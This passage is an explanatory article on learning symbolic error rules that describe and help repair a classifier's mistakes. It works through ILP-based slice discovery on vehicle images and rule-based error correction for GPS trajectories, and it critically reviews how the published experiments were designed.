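# Symbolic rules that explain and repair the errors of statistical classifiers

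## How a rule can describe a classifier's errors

A classifier is a model, trained on examples, that assigns a label to each input, such as "bicycle" to a photograph or "walking" to a track of GPS points. Many classifiers are neural networks, which store what they have learned in many numerical weights, and nobody can tell from those weights why one photograph was labeled "bicycle" and the next "motorcycle". But the inputs they get wrong often have something in common. In *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera mention a study in which object recognition models did systematically worse on household items from non-Western countries and low-income communities. A slice is a group of inputs that share stated features, such as "bicycles facing north", and slice discovery is the search for slices on which a classifier does badly.

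One family of methods adds a second, symbolic learner that compares the cases the classifier got wrong with those it got right. The learner expresses the difference as an error rule, which states the conditions under which the classifier tends to be wrong. The rule is written in logic, or something close to it, so a person can read, dispute and edit it. People then use the rule to catch errors, replace labels or decide what new training data to collect.

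### Five steps

The systems differ a good deal in their parts but share a procedure.

1. Run the trained classifier on cases whose true labels are known. These are usually validation cases, which the classifier did not see in training, because a network may get nearly all of its training cases right and leave few errors to learn from. (There are exceptions. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (2023) learns its rules from the training data.)
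2. Split the cases into wrong and right. Collevati and colleagues do this one class at a time. Where an image holds several objects, they count it as wrong if the classifier mislabelled at least one object of the class in question.
3. Describe each case with predicates, features written so that they are true or false of a case, such as north(x). The set of available predicates is the vocabulary. For images the description often takes the form of a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in the image, their attributes and their relations.
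4. Learn a rule that holds for many of the wrong cases and few of the right ones.
5. Act on the rule.

Several kinds of learner can do the fourth step. Inductive logic programming (ILP) starts from background facts B, a set of positive examples and a set of negative examples, and searches for a hypothesis h such that B and h together entail every positive example and no negative one. The classifier's errors serve as the positive examples, so the learner searches for a definition of "hard for this classifier". For real errors, such a hypothesis rarely exists, so practical ILP systems accept rules that miss some errors and cover some correct cases.

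Collevati and colleagues run all five steps in one system. They train YOLOv5, an object detector, on computer-generated scenes of vehicles. One rule the system produces is that a scene is hard if it contains a utility bike facing north. They then generate more scenes that fit the rules and train the network further on them.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 validation images wrong. A learner produces the rule "bicycle and facing north". The rule holds for 40 images, and the classifier gets 30 of those wrong.

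| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle facing north | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| All other images | 70 | 890 | 960 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The rule's support is the share of cases to which it applies, here 40 of 1,000 validation images, or 4%. Some papers count support only over the cases that received a particular label, so a support figure is hard to interpret without its denominator. The rule's confidence is the share of those cases in which its conclusion is true, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The base error rate is 10%, so an image that fits the rule is 7.5 times as likely to be misclassified as an image picked at random. The rule's confidence is unrelated to the confidence score that many classifiers attach to their predictions.

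A third figure, which is easy to leave out, is the share of all errors that the rule covers, here 30 of 100, or 30%. A perfect repair for north-facing bicycles would raise accuracy from 90% to 93% and leave the other 70 errors in place.

A rule with higher confidence tends to have lower coverage. Suppose that the 1,000 images contain 100 bicycles and that the classifier misses 35 of them. The rule "bicycle" covers 35% of all errors, but its confidence is also only 35%. The rule "bicycle and facing north and red" might hold for 12 images, all of them errors, which gives it 100% confidence but only 12% coverage. Calculation alone can't determine which rule is best, because that depends on how harmful missed errors and false alarms are.

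Recall and precision are two common measures for a single class. Recall is the share of a class's true members that the classifier finds. For bicycles, it is 65 of 100, or 65%. Precision is the share of predictions of the class that are right. If the classifier outputs "bicycle" for 70 images and 65 of them are bicycles, precision is 93%. An engineer who looked only at overall accuracy and precision would see little wrong with this classifier. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (2025) describes two ways of using these measures to guide a rule learner. One raises precision while limiting the loss of recall, and the other optimises F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

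With a base error rate of 10%, we would expect about 4 errors among 40 images by chance, so 30 errors are far too many to attribute to chance if somebody wrote the rule down in advance. But a learner that tries many thousands of rules on 100 errors will find some that fit by chance.

### Association and cause

A confidence of 75% means that the classifier is wrong in 75% of the cases where the rule's condition holds. The calculation does not explain why, and very different situations would produce the same table.

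The training set may have contained few or no north-facing bicycles. This would be a data gap, a combination of features that is missing or rare in the training data, and the repair would be to collect more photographs of them.

Or the labels may be wrong. If the annotators mistook north-facing bicycles for motorcycles and the classifier did not, then the 30 "errors" are the annotators' mistakes. Somebody has to correct the labels, and new photographs labelled by the same annotators would add more wrong labels.

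Or the images may be ambiguous. A bicycle pointing straight away from the camera is a thin vertical shape that even a person might not be able to tell from a light motorcycle. More training data cannot restore the missing detail, so the sensible repair is to pass such images to a person or add a second camera.

*Domino* (2022), a slice discovery method that groups images by similarity, uses a related division into rare slices, noisy-label slices and correlation slices. A correlation slice arises when the classifier relies on a regularity that fails for some group. If nearly all the bicycles in the training set stood on cycle paths, the classifier would do worse on bicycles on ordinary roads. In the *Domino* experiments, slice discovery did worse on rare slices than on the other two types for every numerical representation of the images tested, probably because a rare group supplies so few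 examples. This is unfortunate because an error rule suggests the most obvious repair when the errors come from a gap in the training data.

A rule can also give the wrong condition if the vocabulary lacks a predicate for the right one. Suppose the north-facing bicycles in the validation set were all photographed against a low sun. The true condition is "bicycle and backlit", but if the vocabulary has no predicate backlit(x), the rule will use north(x) instead. Well-lit photographs of north-facing bicycles would then do little to correct the errors.

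Some of these possibilities are easy to check. Collevati and colleagues require a rare slice to be both statistically rare (it seldom appears in the data) and functionally rare (the model does badly on it). The table above shows only functional rarity. Establishing statistical rarity requires counting the north-facing bicycles in the training set. Their number in the validation set is no guide, because experimenters often balance that set on purpose. Two people can also label the 40 images independently. If they agree with each other but not with the recorded labels, the recorded labels are suspect. If they disagree with each other, the images are probably ambiguous. The strongest test is to add north-facing bicycles, retrain the model, and check whether errors on the slice fall by more than they do after adding the same number of other images.

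Experimenters can build a known weakness into a classifier to test whether a method finds it. Collevati and colleagues made utility bikes scarce in the training data, so they knew the cause of the errors before they learned any rule. Someone who deploys a classifier does not know the cause in advance.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) extend this objection in *CB-SLICE*. They argue that most slice discovery methods produce explanations unconnected to how the model reaches its predictions, so the explanations only approximate the source of the error and may be inaccurate. They use concept bottleneck models, networks that must first predict named concepts and then derive the label from them. This brings the explanation closer to the cause of the error, but it requires a classifier built this way.

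### Rules that imitate a classifier

Extracting rules from neural networks is an older goal than explaining their errors, and a different one. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a systematic review from July 2026, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano define extraction by three conditions: the method leaves the network unchanged, it returns a symbolic model whose predictions approximate the network's, and the model has an explicit meaning that people can interpret. An error rule typically meets the first and third conditions but is not meant to approximate the network's predictions. For example, the rule "bicycle and facing north" indicates that the classifier's label will probably be wrong, but not which label it will output.

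The older line of work was well under way by the early 1990s. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) wanted to correct imperfect rules that people had supplied. Their system, KBANN, turned the rules into a network, adjusted the weights by ordinary training, and then converted the trained network back into rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". They warned that extracted rules can both miss part of what the network does and add things it does not do. A few years later, *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, presented TREPAN, which needs no access to the network's interior. TREPAN generates inputs, obtains the network's label for each, and grows a decision tree (a branching series of tests) that imitates those labels. At each stage it expands the branch with the highest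 value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the share on which the tree and network agree. Craven and Shavlik distinguished fidelity from accuracy, the share of cases labelled correctly. On a heart-disease data set of 303 patients, the network was right in 84.5% of cases and the tree in 81.8%, and the two agreed in 94.1%. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies the same idea to classifiers based on the language model BERT.

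High overall fidelity does not guarantee that a tree reproduces the network's errors well. If the heart-disease task has only two labels, the three percentages imply that the tree copied about 95% of the network's correct decisions and about 90% of its mistakes, or some 42 out of 47. *NN2Rules* (2022) reports fidelity separately on the test cases that the network got wrong, since people often want explanations for debugging. But even a tree that copied every mistake would not mark any of them as mistakes, because that requires the true labels.

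The need for true labels is also the main practical limitation of error rules. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each test in its tree, and it can generate as many as it needs because the network labels them. An error-rule learner cannot do this unless it has a simulator or another source of true labels. In the worked example, it has only 100 errors, and it cannot find more by querying the classifier.

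*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 methods for extraction and 117 for the reverse operation, injection, which makes a network follow rules that people supply. It treats extraction as a way to inspect models and injection as a way to control them. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025 and concluded that extraction has reached a plateau. They counted 37 extraction studies in 2020–2022 and 35 from 2023 to June 2025, while studies of hybrids (networks with symbolic reasoning built in) rose from 46 to 69. But the second period is half a year shorter, so the yearly rate of extraction studies rose slightly, although their share of the total fell from 37% to 24%. The review also describes a persistent problem, which is that compact rule sets miss edge cases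 and larger ones become unreadable. Error rules partly avoid this problem because they are meant to cover edge cases and have less to describe (100 failures instead of 1,000 decisions).

### Where the predicates come from

In the easiest case, the attributes are already recorded. Collevati and colleagues use Super-CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated vehicle scenes whose generating program also stores the colour, size, material and direction of every vehicle. Sensor logs and table columns work equally well. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* uses the term "metacognitive condition" for any aspect of the environment, the sensor, the model or the metadata that may cause the model to be incorrect. It gives the example of a car classifier, where a rule infers an error if the prediction is "Toyota" and the condition for American cars holds. People design the conditions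 from which a program learns the rules, so much of the expert judgement comes before learning starts.

Ordinary photographs carry no such records, so other models must supply the predicates. For ImageNet, a large collection of real photographs, Collevati and colleagues generate scene graphs with external tools. *LADDER* (2024) gives a language model a short list of sentences and has it propose attributes the classifier may depend on, and more sentences to test each one. A similarity score measures how well each image matches the sentences for an attribute. Images that score below a threshold count as lacking the attribute, and they form a candidate slice if their error rate is well above that of the whole class.

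Predicates obtained in this way are also predictions, and their errors make the rules less reliable. Suppose a tool that detects which way a bicycle faces is wrong at random 10% of the time, whether or not the bicycle faces north. The rule "bicycle and facing north" then matches 36 images of bicycles that do face north and 6 of bicycles that don't, and its confidence drops from 75% to about 65%. The drop could be larger if the tool fails on the same images as the classifier, which is quite likely when both were trained on similar photographs.

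The remaining source is the network's own internal units. They lie on the path from input to output, so a rule built from them stays closer to what the classifier computes, but it is hard to know what each unit stands for. Towell and Shavlik had names for most of their units because the units came from written rules. They assumed that each unit was either almost fully on or almost fully off, and that training did not change its meaning. They found that the meanings "usually are quite stable" but cited earlier work that doubted this in general. The units of a network trained from scratch have no names, so somebody has to inspect what activates each unit and name it. Concept bottleneck models fix the names in advance, but Stan and colleagues note that concepts outside the chosen set stay invisible and that information can leak misleadingly through the named ones.

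### What to do with a rule

A repair is any change that reduces the errors found. The least invasive kind changes the classifier's outputs but not the classifier itself. In the 2023 movement study, detection rules identify tracks that the classifier has probably mislabelled, and correction rules then assign them another label.

The rule from the worked example cannot do this as it stands, because its first predicate, bicycle(x), comes from the annotation, which is not available in service. A usable rule has to start from the predicted label, as the Toyota rule does. Suppose the classifier labelled all 30 of the north-facing bicycles it missed as motorcycles, and also correctly labelled 20 north-facing motorcycles. The rule "predicted motorcycle and facing north" then holds for 50 images with a confidence of 60%. If these images are flagged for review, a person checks 50 images and finds 30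 errors. Relabelling all 50 as bicycles corrects 30 labels and makes 20 wrong, so total errors fall only from 100 to 90. Recall for bicycles rises from 65% to 95%, while precision drops from 93% to 79%.

Adding training data avoids the problem, since whoever collects or generates an image can know what is in it. Collevati and colleagues use the Super-CLEVR generator to draw new scenes that satisfy the learned rules. For ImageNet, they search the full collection for photographs that match. In both cases, they retrain the network on the enlarged set. This repair suits errors caused by gaps in the training data, but it requires matching images, which may be hard to find for rare kinds of real photographs.

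Retraining on new data changes the network's weights too, but there is a more direct way to change them, which is to put the rule itself into the training objective. Stan and colleagues give the general form as

L(θ) + λ L_sym(θ; C),

where θ stands for the weights, L is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels, C is the set of rules, L_sym measures how far the network violates them, and λ sets how much that matters. A larger λ enforces the rules more strictly and can cost accuracy if they are incomplete or wrong. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* describes earlier work that took learned detection rules and retrained the model with a Logic Tensor Network, a framework that turns logical formulas into a quantity that training can optimise. It helps that the rules are already in logic. It does not make them true: if training treated "predicted motorcycle and facing north"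 as a certain sign of error, it would penalise the network for the 20 motorcycles that it labels correctly.

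## Logic rules for vehicles that an image model misclassifies

Collevati and colleagues tested their system first on computer-generated scenes of vehicles and then on photographs. The repairs raised recall for the worst class of vehicle from 80% to 98%. It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from the logic rules, because the experimenters introduced the failures deliberately and never tried a repair without the rules.

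### Turning misclassified images into examples

An ILP system works on facts, so each validation image is first converted into a list of facts. Scene 19 of the Super-CLEVR validation set contains a large yellow metal utility bike facing south, plus some other vehicles. The facts about the bike include contains(s19, o0_19), yellow(o0_19) and south(o0_19), and the full list covers every attribute of every vehicle. For generated scenes, the facts come from the generator's records, so they are correct.

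Scenes with errors then become the positive examples and scenes without them the negative ones. If the network mislabelled an urban bicycle in scene 19, for example, the positive examples for that class include hard(s19). This is the rule that Collevati and colleagues arrived at for the class "motorcycle":

hard(V0) :- contains(V0,V1), dirtbike(V1), north(V1).

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". The variable V0 can stand for any scene, and V1 for any object. The rule means that a scene is hard if it contains an object that is a dirtbike and faces north. V1 occurs in all three conditions, so a single vehicle has to satisfy all of them. A scene with a dirtbike facing south and a sedan facing north does not match the rule.

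Each scene contains three to six vehicles, and a positive example does not indicate which of them the network misclassified. A rule can therefore describe a vehicle that the network classified correctly. Of one learner's eight rules for the class "offroad car", which consists of pickup trucks and SUVs, three involved double-decker buses and three involved pickup trucks. The experimenters could have avoided this problem by marking the individual vehicles that the network misclassified, since the detector labels each vehicle separately.

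The 2025 experiments also pool all wrong labels, so the encoding does not record which one the network gave. In their original 2024 design, Collevati and colleagues took two classes at a time and compared images of one class that the network had mistaken for the other with images it had classified correctly. Rules learned that way would describe one kind of confusion, such as labeling utility bikes as sports bicycles.

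Users of most ILP systems declare which predicates may appear in a rule before the search starts (the mode bias), but the remaining space is still large. Super-CLEVR has 21 vehicle types, 8 colours, 8 directions, 2 sizes and 2 materials. A rule can fix or ignore each attribute, which gives 22 × 9 × 9 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 16,037 descriptions of a single vehicle, not counting rules that use "not" or include a second vehicle. Many of these descriptions fit only a few images. At an average of 4.5 vehicles per scene, the 2,500 validation scenes contain about 540 utility bikes, and only about 8 of those are yellow and face south. Yet "yellow utility bike facing south" was one of the learned rules. Among 16,037 descriptions, a few will match a cluster of errors that small by chance.

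### Popper, FOLD-R++ and FastLAS

Collevati and colleagues ran three ILP systems on the same examples. The systems differ mainly in how they price a rule's mistakes.

Popper generates a candidate set of rules, tests it on the examples, and uses each failure to exclude families of similar candidates. In the mode used for these experiments, it looks for the set with the lowest total of rule length and misclassified examples. The dirtbike rule has four parts (its conclusion and three conditions), so including it lowers the total only if it accounts for more than about four errors. Popper's rules in these experiments don't use "not".

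FOLD-R++ takes a table in which each row is a scene and the columns list the first vehicle's type, colour, size and other attributes, followed by those of each later vehicle. It learns default rules with exceptions, such as "hard if A, unless B". A setting called the exception ratio limits how many correct cases a rule may cover for each error it covers. The experimenters tried ratios of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which correspond to minimum confidences of 80%, 67% and 57%. The example rule in the previous section covered 30 errors and 10 correct cases, a ratio of 0.33, so it would be rejected at 0.25 but accepted at 0.5 and 0.75.

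FastLAS finds the set of rules with the lowest total penalty under a scoring function that the user writes. On the generated scenes, the penalty was 4 points for every error left uncovered, 2 for every correct case covered, and 10, 20 or 30 for every rule, depending on the setting. Adding a rule therefore lowers the total if 4 × (errors covered) − 2 × (correct cases covered) exceeds the penalty for the rule itself. For a rule that covers many images, a confidence (the share of covered images that are errors) only a little above one third is enough. Further conditions on a vehicle's attributes added no penalty in the published encoding, which probably explains why some rules are so specific, such as one that covers purple utility bikes that are not large and do not face east or southeast.

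In 2024, Collevati and colleagues were still experimenting with ILASP, which is more general than FastLAS but much slower, and they expected to have to trade expressiveness for speed. Their 2024 design was meant to produce rules about relations between objects, which they believed no earlier slice discovery method could do. The 2025 experiments dropped ILASP and include no relations such as "a bicycle next to a car", and each rule chosen for repair lists the attributes of one vehicle. Such rules need little of what ILP can do. FOLD-R++, which reads a plain table, was the most reliable of the three on the generated scenes, and other methods search tables for error-prone groups without using ILP.

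### Planting rare vehicles

For the first experiment, Collevati and colleagues generated 10,000 training scenes and made five vehicle types rare: dirtbikes, articulated buses, utility bikes, pickup trucks and private jets. Each of these made up 0.05% of all vehicles, or roughly 22 vehicles, compared with about 2,800 for each of the other 16 types. In the validation set, all 21 types were equally common.

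Errors appeared when the labelling scheme put similar-looking vehicles into different classes; rarity alone did not cause them. YOLOv5 was trained on the same scenes under five schemes. Recall was 100% for every class in a two-class scheme ("air vehicle" and "land vehicle") and in a three-class scheme that separated two-wheelers from multi-wheelers. A dirtbike looks like a mountain bike, but both are two-wheeled land vehicles, so confusing them causes no error in either scheme. Under Super-CLEVR's original five classes, recall for "motorcycle" fell to 94%. A nine-class scheme produced four weak classes, with "urban bicycle" the worst at 80%, and a scheme based on the vehicles' purpose also produced four.

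That makes nine weak classes, meaning classes with a recall of 95% or less. The experimenters chose this cut-off after seeing the results, and three of the nine classes have a recall of exactly 95%.

A class can have a high recall even when the recall for one of its types is much lower. "Urban bicycle" contains equal numbers of tandem bikes and utility bikes. If the network recognised every tandem bike, a recall of 80% for the class would mean 60% for utility bikes. "Urban vehicle", in the scheme based on purpose, has seven types, so its recall of 95% is compatible with a recall of only 65% for utility bikes. Collevati and colleagues report recall by class, not for the rare types or the groups that their rules describe.

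### From 445 learned rules to 11

For each weak class, the experimenters ran Popper 3 times and the other two systems 9 times each, varying the settings and using 25%, 50% or 100% of the validation images. They counted a run as successful if at least one of its rules agreed with a candidate rule they later chose for that class.

By this measure, FOLD-R++ succeeded on all nine classes, in 72 of its 81 runs. Popper succeeded on six classes, in 14 of 27 runs. FastLAS found a rule for every class in at least one setting, but it succeeded in only 41 of 81 runs, and it exceeded the one-hour time limit on three classes with the full sample. Collevati and colleagues suggest that Popper did worse because its rules could not use "not". Its penalty for rule length may be another reason. By a rough count, the three classes it missed were among the four with the fewest errors for a rule to correct.

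The runs produced 445 rules, which were too many and too specific to use directly, so the experimenters looked for recurring attributes and merged the rules into 11 simpler candidates. Each candidate had to agree with at least a third of the rules learned for its class. For "motorcycle", 36 of 37 rules involved dirtbikes and 33 also specified north, which gave the rule quoted above.

This vote counts learned rules, not misclassified images. Readers cannot tell from the published tables how many errors each candidate covers or how often the network is wrong when a candidate applies. The votes are also not independent, since all the runs for a class used the same images or subsets of them, and a system that produces more rules gets more votes.

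A single rule can decide the vote. The candidate "utility bike facing south" agreed with 26 of the 76 rules for "urban bicycle", or 34.2%, and would have missed the threshold with 25. One of the 26 seems to be the FastLAS rule about purple utility bikes that do not face east or southeast. FastLAS produced four rules in that run, and three are counted as agreeing with south in the published results, although only two specify it. The purple rule allows south, but it also allows north and west. South may still be a real weakness of the image model, because Popper found it in all three of its runs.

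A run counted as a success only if it agreed with the chosen candidate, so whenever several systems succeeded, they were almost certain to identify the same cause. In their discussion, Collevati and colleagues nevertheless treat this agreement as a reason for confidence.

The better evidence for the method is that, in all nine classes, the vehicle type in the candidate rule was one that the experimenters had made rare. However, a simple count of the training set would have found the same types, since five types had about 22 vehicles each and sixteen had thousands.

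The second attribute is more interesting because the experimenters didn't deliberately introduce it. They made dirtbikes rare whichever way they faced, but the learners still singled out the ones facing north. The learners also singled out rubber pickup trucks and large metal private jets.

Chance could have produced some of this. If a program assigns 22 dirtbikes to eight directions at random, the probability is about 38% that at least one direction gets none. The network would then do worse on that direction because it had never seen a dirtbike facing that way. Finding the same direction under two labelling schemes does not rule this out, because all five versions of the network used the same training scenes. Two other observations make chance less likely. Dirtbikes, articulated buses and utility bikes were all hard to classify when facing north, and chance would rarely produce the same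 direction for all three. North-facing utility bikes also remained the main problem after the experimenters had added several hundred scenes of utility bikes facing north or south. Something about the view itself therefore probably makes these vehicles hard to tell from similar ones. Counting the directions in the training records would help settle the question.

### Running times

Running time is a practical limit on ILP, and these experiments were small. The table gives the running times for the class "motorcycle" with the first setting tried for each system.

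| System | 25% of validation images | 50% | 100% | Growth from 25% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 2.9 s | 13.3 s | 29.8 s | 10-fold |
| FOLD-R++ | 38 s | 80 s | 291 s | 8-fold |
| FastLAS | 164 s | 710 s | 1,980 s | 12-fold |

The sample grew fourfold, and the running time grew by a factor of 8 to 12. If the same pattern held for a validation set of 25,000 images, a single run would take about 23 minutes with Popper, about 2.4 hours with FOLD-R++ and about 34 hours with FastLAS. These projections are crude because they rest on single timings and the growth between steps is uneven. But in the first round, 21 runs for each of nine classes already took about 37 hours of computing, 29 of them for FastLAS.

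Users can work with a smaller sample. With 25% of the images, FOLD-R++ found a matching rule for eight of the nine classes. More data did not always help. For "offroad car" and "specialized vehicle", it found a matching rule with 25% and 100% of the images but not with 50%.

These times also depend on settings that Collevati and colleagues tuned by hand. They list this manual tuning among the method's limitations. FastLAS was especially sensitive to these settings. On the photographs, the rule costs that had worked for the generated scenes often prevented it from learning any rules, so the researchers had to lower the costs.

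### Repairing the network

For each rare type involved, the experimenters generated 500 new scenes that matched the candidate rules, added them to the training set and continued training. The last two columns of the table show recall on the validation set.

| Labelling scheme | Class | Vehicles in the new scenes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes | Motorcycle | Dirtbikes facing north | 94% | 99% |
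| Nine classes | Urban bicycle | Utility bikes facing north or south | 80% | 94% |
| Nine classes | Sports motorcycle | Dirtbikes facing north | 86% | 96% |
| Nine classes | Specialized bus | Articulated buses facing north | 91% | 96% |
| Nine classes | Offroad car | Rubber pickup trucks | 92% | 98% |
| By purpose | High-speed vehicle | Large metal private jets | 92% | 96% |
| By purpose | Specialized vehicle | Articulated buses facing north | 95% | 98% |
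| By purpose | Offroad vehicle | Rubber pickup trucks | 95% | 97% |
| By purpose | Urban vehicle | Utility bikes facing north or south | 95% | 97% |

All nine classes improved, and no other class lost more than one percentage point. "Urban bicycle" was still below the cut-off, so the experimenters repeated the procedure for it. This time 44 of 52 rules specified utility bikes facing north. The experimenters trained the network on another 500 scenes, using a lower learning rate to preserve what it had already learned, and recall rose from 94% to 98%. "Offroad car" and "sports bicycle" each lost one percentage point.

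Extra training time alone probably does not explain the gains. The weak classes stayed weak after 80, 160 and 320 passes through the original scenes, but 20 to 40 passes were enough to improve them once the new scenes were added. The network needed more examples of the rare types, and adding 500 scenes increased the number of vehicles of a rare type more than twentyfold.

The gains look smaller for "urban vehicle". Because the class contains seven types, the network could reach a recall of 97% and still miss about a fifth of the utility bikes.

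### The same procedure on photographs

The first version of Collevati and colleagues' journal article used only Super-CLEVR. They added photographs from ImageNet after the reviewers asked for more datasets. The new experiment has 11 types of vehicle in five classes, and each class again separates some types from their lookalikes. The 3,634 training photographs consist of 500 for each of seven common types, 53 for jeeps, and 27 each for tandem bicycles, mopeds and station wagons. The validation set has 200 photographs of each type.

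GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that can describe images, wrote the scene graphs, and the experimenters corrected them by hand. The vocabulary covers the setting (background, snow, time of day, number of people) and the vehicle's type, colour, orientation, position and visibility. Because of the manual corrections, the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with uncorrected machine-generated descriptions.

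The trained network classified 80.32% of the validation photographs correctly. It did worst on "leisure vehicle" (62.25%), a class that contains motorhomes and the rare tandem bicycles. Three other classes fell below a new cut-off of 86%, while "van", at 88%, stayed above it.

The ranking of the three systems changed. FastLAS found matching rules for all four weak classes, FOLD-R++ for three, and Popper only for "leisure vehicle". All three were fast because each class had only 400 to 600 photographs. No FastLAS run took more than half a minute, and FOLD-R++ needed less than a tenth of a second. FastLAS produced 408 of the 501 rules, so it dominated the vote. For "offroad vehicle", all six FOLD-R++ rules involved mountain bikes, but 61 of the 94 FastLAS rules involved jeeps, the planted type, so "jeep" became the candidate.

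Each of the four candidates contains only a vehicle type: tandem bicycle, moped, jeep or station wagon. The vocabulary also included snow, darkness, orientation and partial visibility, but none was common enough to enter a candidate. This weakens the case for using the method on photographs. The vehicle types are ImageNet labels that the experimenters had merged into broader classes, so the corrected scene graphs added nothing to the final rules that the original labels did not contain. Each class has only two or three types, so anyone could have made the same choice without a rule learner by calculating accuracy for each of the 11 types or counting the training photographs.

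To repair the model, the experimenters added 1,866 photographs, which brought every rare type up to 500. After ten more passes through the data, overall accuracy was 90.55%. Accuracy on "leisure vehicle" rose from 62.25% to 90%, on "motorcycle" from 83.5% to 96%, on "passenger car" from 80.75% to 90.25%, and on "offroad vehicle" from 85% to 90.5%.

The score for "van" fell from 88% to 85.75%, a loss of nine photographs out of 400. This may be partly chance, but the resemblance of minivans to station wagons and jeeps could also explain it. When the network had been trained on few of either, it was probably less likely to mislabel a minivan as "passenger car" or "offroad vehicle". Collevati and colleagues also think that better results on similar vehicles caused the drop.

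Since "van" was now below the cut-off, the experimenters ran a second round. Only FastLAS produced relevant rules, and these pointed to minivans, so the experimenters added 500 minivan photographs and continued training. Accuracy for vans fell from 85.75% to 85.5%. They concluded that balancing the data further would probably not fix the remaining errors.

The experiment does not justify that conclusion. The learning rate in the second round was 0.00000001, one hundred-thousandth of the rate in the first. With Adam, the training algorithm, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Ten passes through 6,000 photographs in batches of 16 take 3,750 steps, so a typical weight could move by no more than about 0.00004. The network therefore had almost no opportunity to learn from the new minivans. Consistent with this, overall accuracy was exactly 90.91% after both 10 and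 20 passes. It is still unknown whether more photographs of minivans would help.

Both experiments also test only one kind of failure, because every failure that the experimenters planted came from rarity, the easiest cause to confirm by counting. In the first version of the article, Collevati and colleagues opened with a different kind, in models that look for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. These models rely on the presence of a chest drain, which is used in treatment, so they tend to miss patients who have not been treated yet. This is a correlation slice, and adding rare types of patient at random would not necessarily repair it. A rule such as "collapsed lung and no chest drain" would be useful to a hospital. Tests on failures that nobody planted are covered later, with the larger comparisons.

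### Would other images have worked as well?

Both experiments compare the repaired network only with the unrepaired one. Neither includes a control with the same number of images added without using the rules. A reviewer raised this and suggested simple baselines from active learning, a field that studies which new examples a model should train on. Collevati and colleagues replied that a direct performance comparison was not applicable because other systems do not produce symbolic rules. They added a discussion of the technical differences instead.

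This doesn't justify leaving out the comparison, because the outcome of a repair is the network's recall, which anyone can measure however the new images were chosen. Readable rules may be worth having for their own sake, but that benefit is separate from higher recall.

A control matters here because adding balanced data, without looking at any errors, might have repaired the classifier nearly as well. In the nine-class scheme, the experimenters added 2,000 scenes. If they had drawn 2,000 scenes with all 21 types equally common, those scenes would have held about 9,000 vehicles, including about 430 of each rare type, which is not far below the 500 scenes per type that the rules provided. On ImageNet, the repair simply balanced the training set at 500 photographs per type, which many engineers would do before looking at any errors.

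A second control would test the unplanted part of the rules by comparing the effect of adding 500 dirtbikes facing in all directions with that of adding 500 facing north. If the north-facing set repaired more errors, the learner would have found something that counting vehicle types could not reveal. A reviewer asked how sensitive the repair was to the choice of rules. Collevati and colleagues agreed that the question was important but left it to future work.

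Another weakness of the repair figures is that the same validation images were used to choose which version of the trained network to keep, identify the weak classes, learn the rules, decide how long to retrain and measure the improvement. A rule that fits a quirk of these images will lead to new training data that suits the same quirk, so the measured gain will tend to be too high.

The bias is probably small for the largest gains. The new scenes were not copies of validation scenes, and a rise from 80% to 94% is too big to come from choosing the best of three retraining lengths. The bias matters more for the gains of two or three points in the purpose-based scheme, especially since Collevati and colleagues don't report how much recall varies between repeats of the same training. A fresh test set would remove the bias, and one for Super-CLEVR would be easy to make, because the generator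 that made the first 2,500 validation scenes could make another 2,500.

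## Rules that detect and correct errors in classifying GPS trajectories

Collevati and colleagues repaired their networks by training them on more images. Someone who cannot retrain a classifier, or who has no labelled data from the place where it will run, has to work with its outputs. Bowen Xi, Kevin Scaria, Divyagna Bavikadi and Paulo Shakarian designed error detecting and correcting rules (EDCR) for this situation. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (2023; revised workshop version 2025) applies the rules to GPS tracks. The classifier uses a sequence of GPS points to decide whether a person was walking, cycling, driving, or travelling by bus or train.

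IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, funded the work through HAYSTAC, its programme on normal human movement. The programme has to deal with places where people use transport missing from the training data, such as paid scooters, auto-rickshaws in South Asia or boats in Venice. A classifier with five labels, none of them for boats, will mislabel every boat track. Retraining would require labelled boat tracks, which may not exist, but even a warning that the label is unreliable would help.

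### The two kinds of rule

EDCR uses an error rule and a correction rule for each class. The error rule for a class i has the form

error(ω) ← pred_i(ω) ∧ (cond_1(ω) ∨ cond_2(ω) ∨ …).

The arrow means "if", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". ω stands for a track, and pred_i(ω) is true if the classifier gave the track label i. The conditions are the tests that a rule can use. An error rule for "train" might mark the label as wrong if the track is faster than any train in the training data, or if a second network classifies it as a drive. When the rule applies, the label changes to "unknown".

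The correction rule for class i has the form

corr_i(ω) ← (cond_a(ω) ∧ pred_r(ω)) ∨ (cond_b(ω) ∧ pred_t(ω)) ∨ …

Each bracket pairs a condition with a label the classifier assigned. For example, if the classifier labeled a trajectory "train" but it is faster than any train in the training data, the right label is "drive".

Both kinds of rule start from the predicted label, as any rule used in deployment must. They are much simpler than the rules an ILP system can produce. An error rule cannot require two conditions at once, use negation, or describe relations between objects. To use a combination such as "fast and without stops", someone has to supply it as a single condition. Because the rules are so simple, the learner only has to choose which conditions to include.

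### How deleting labels changes precision and recall

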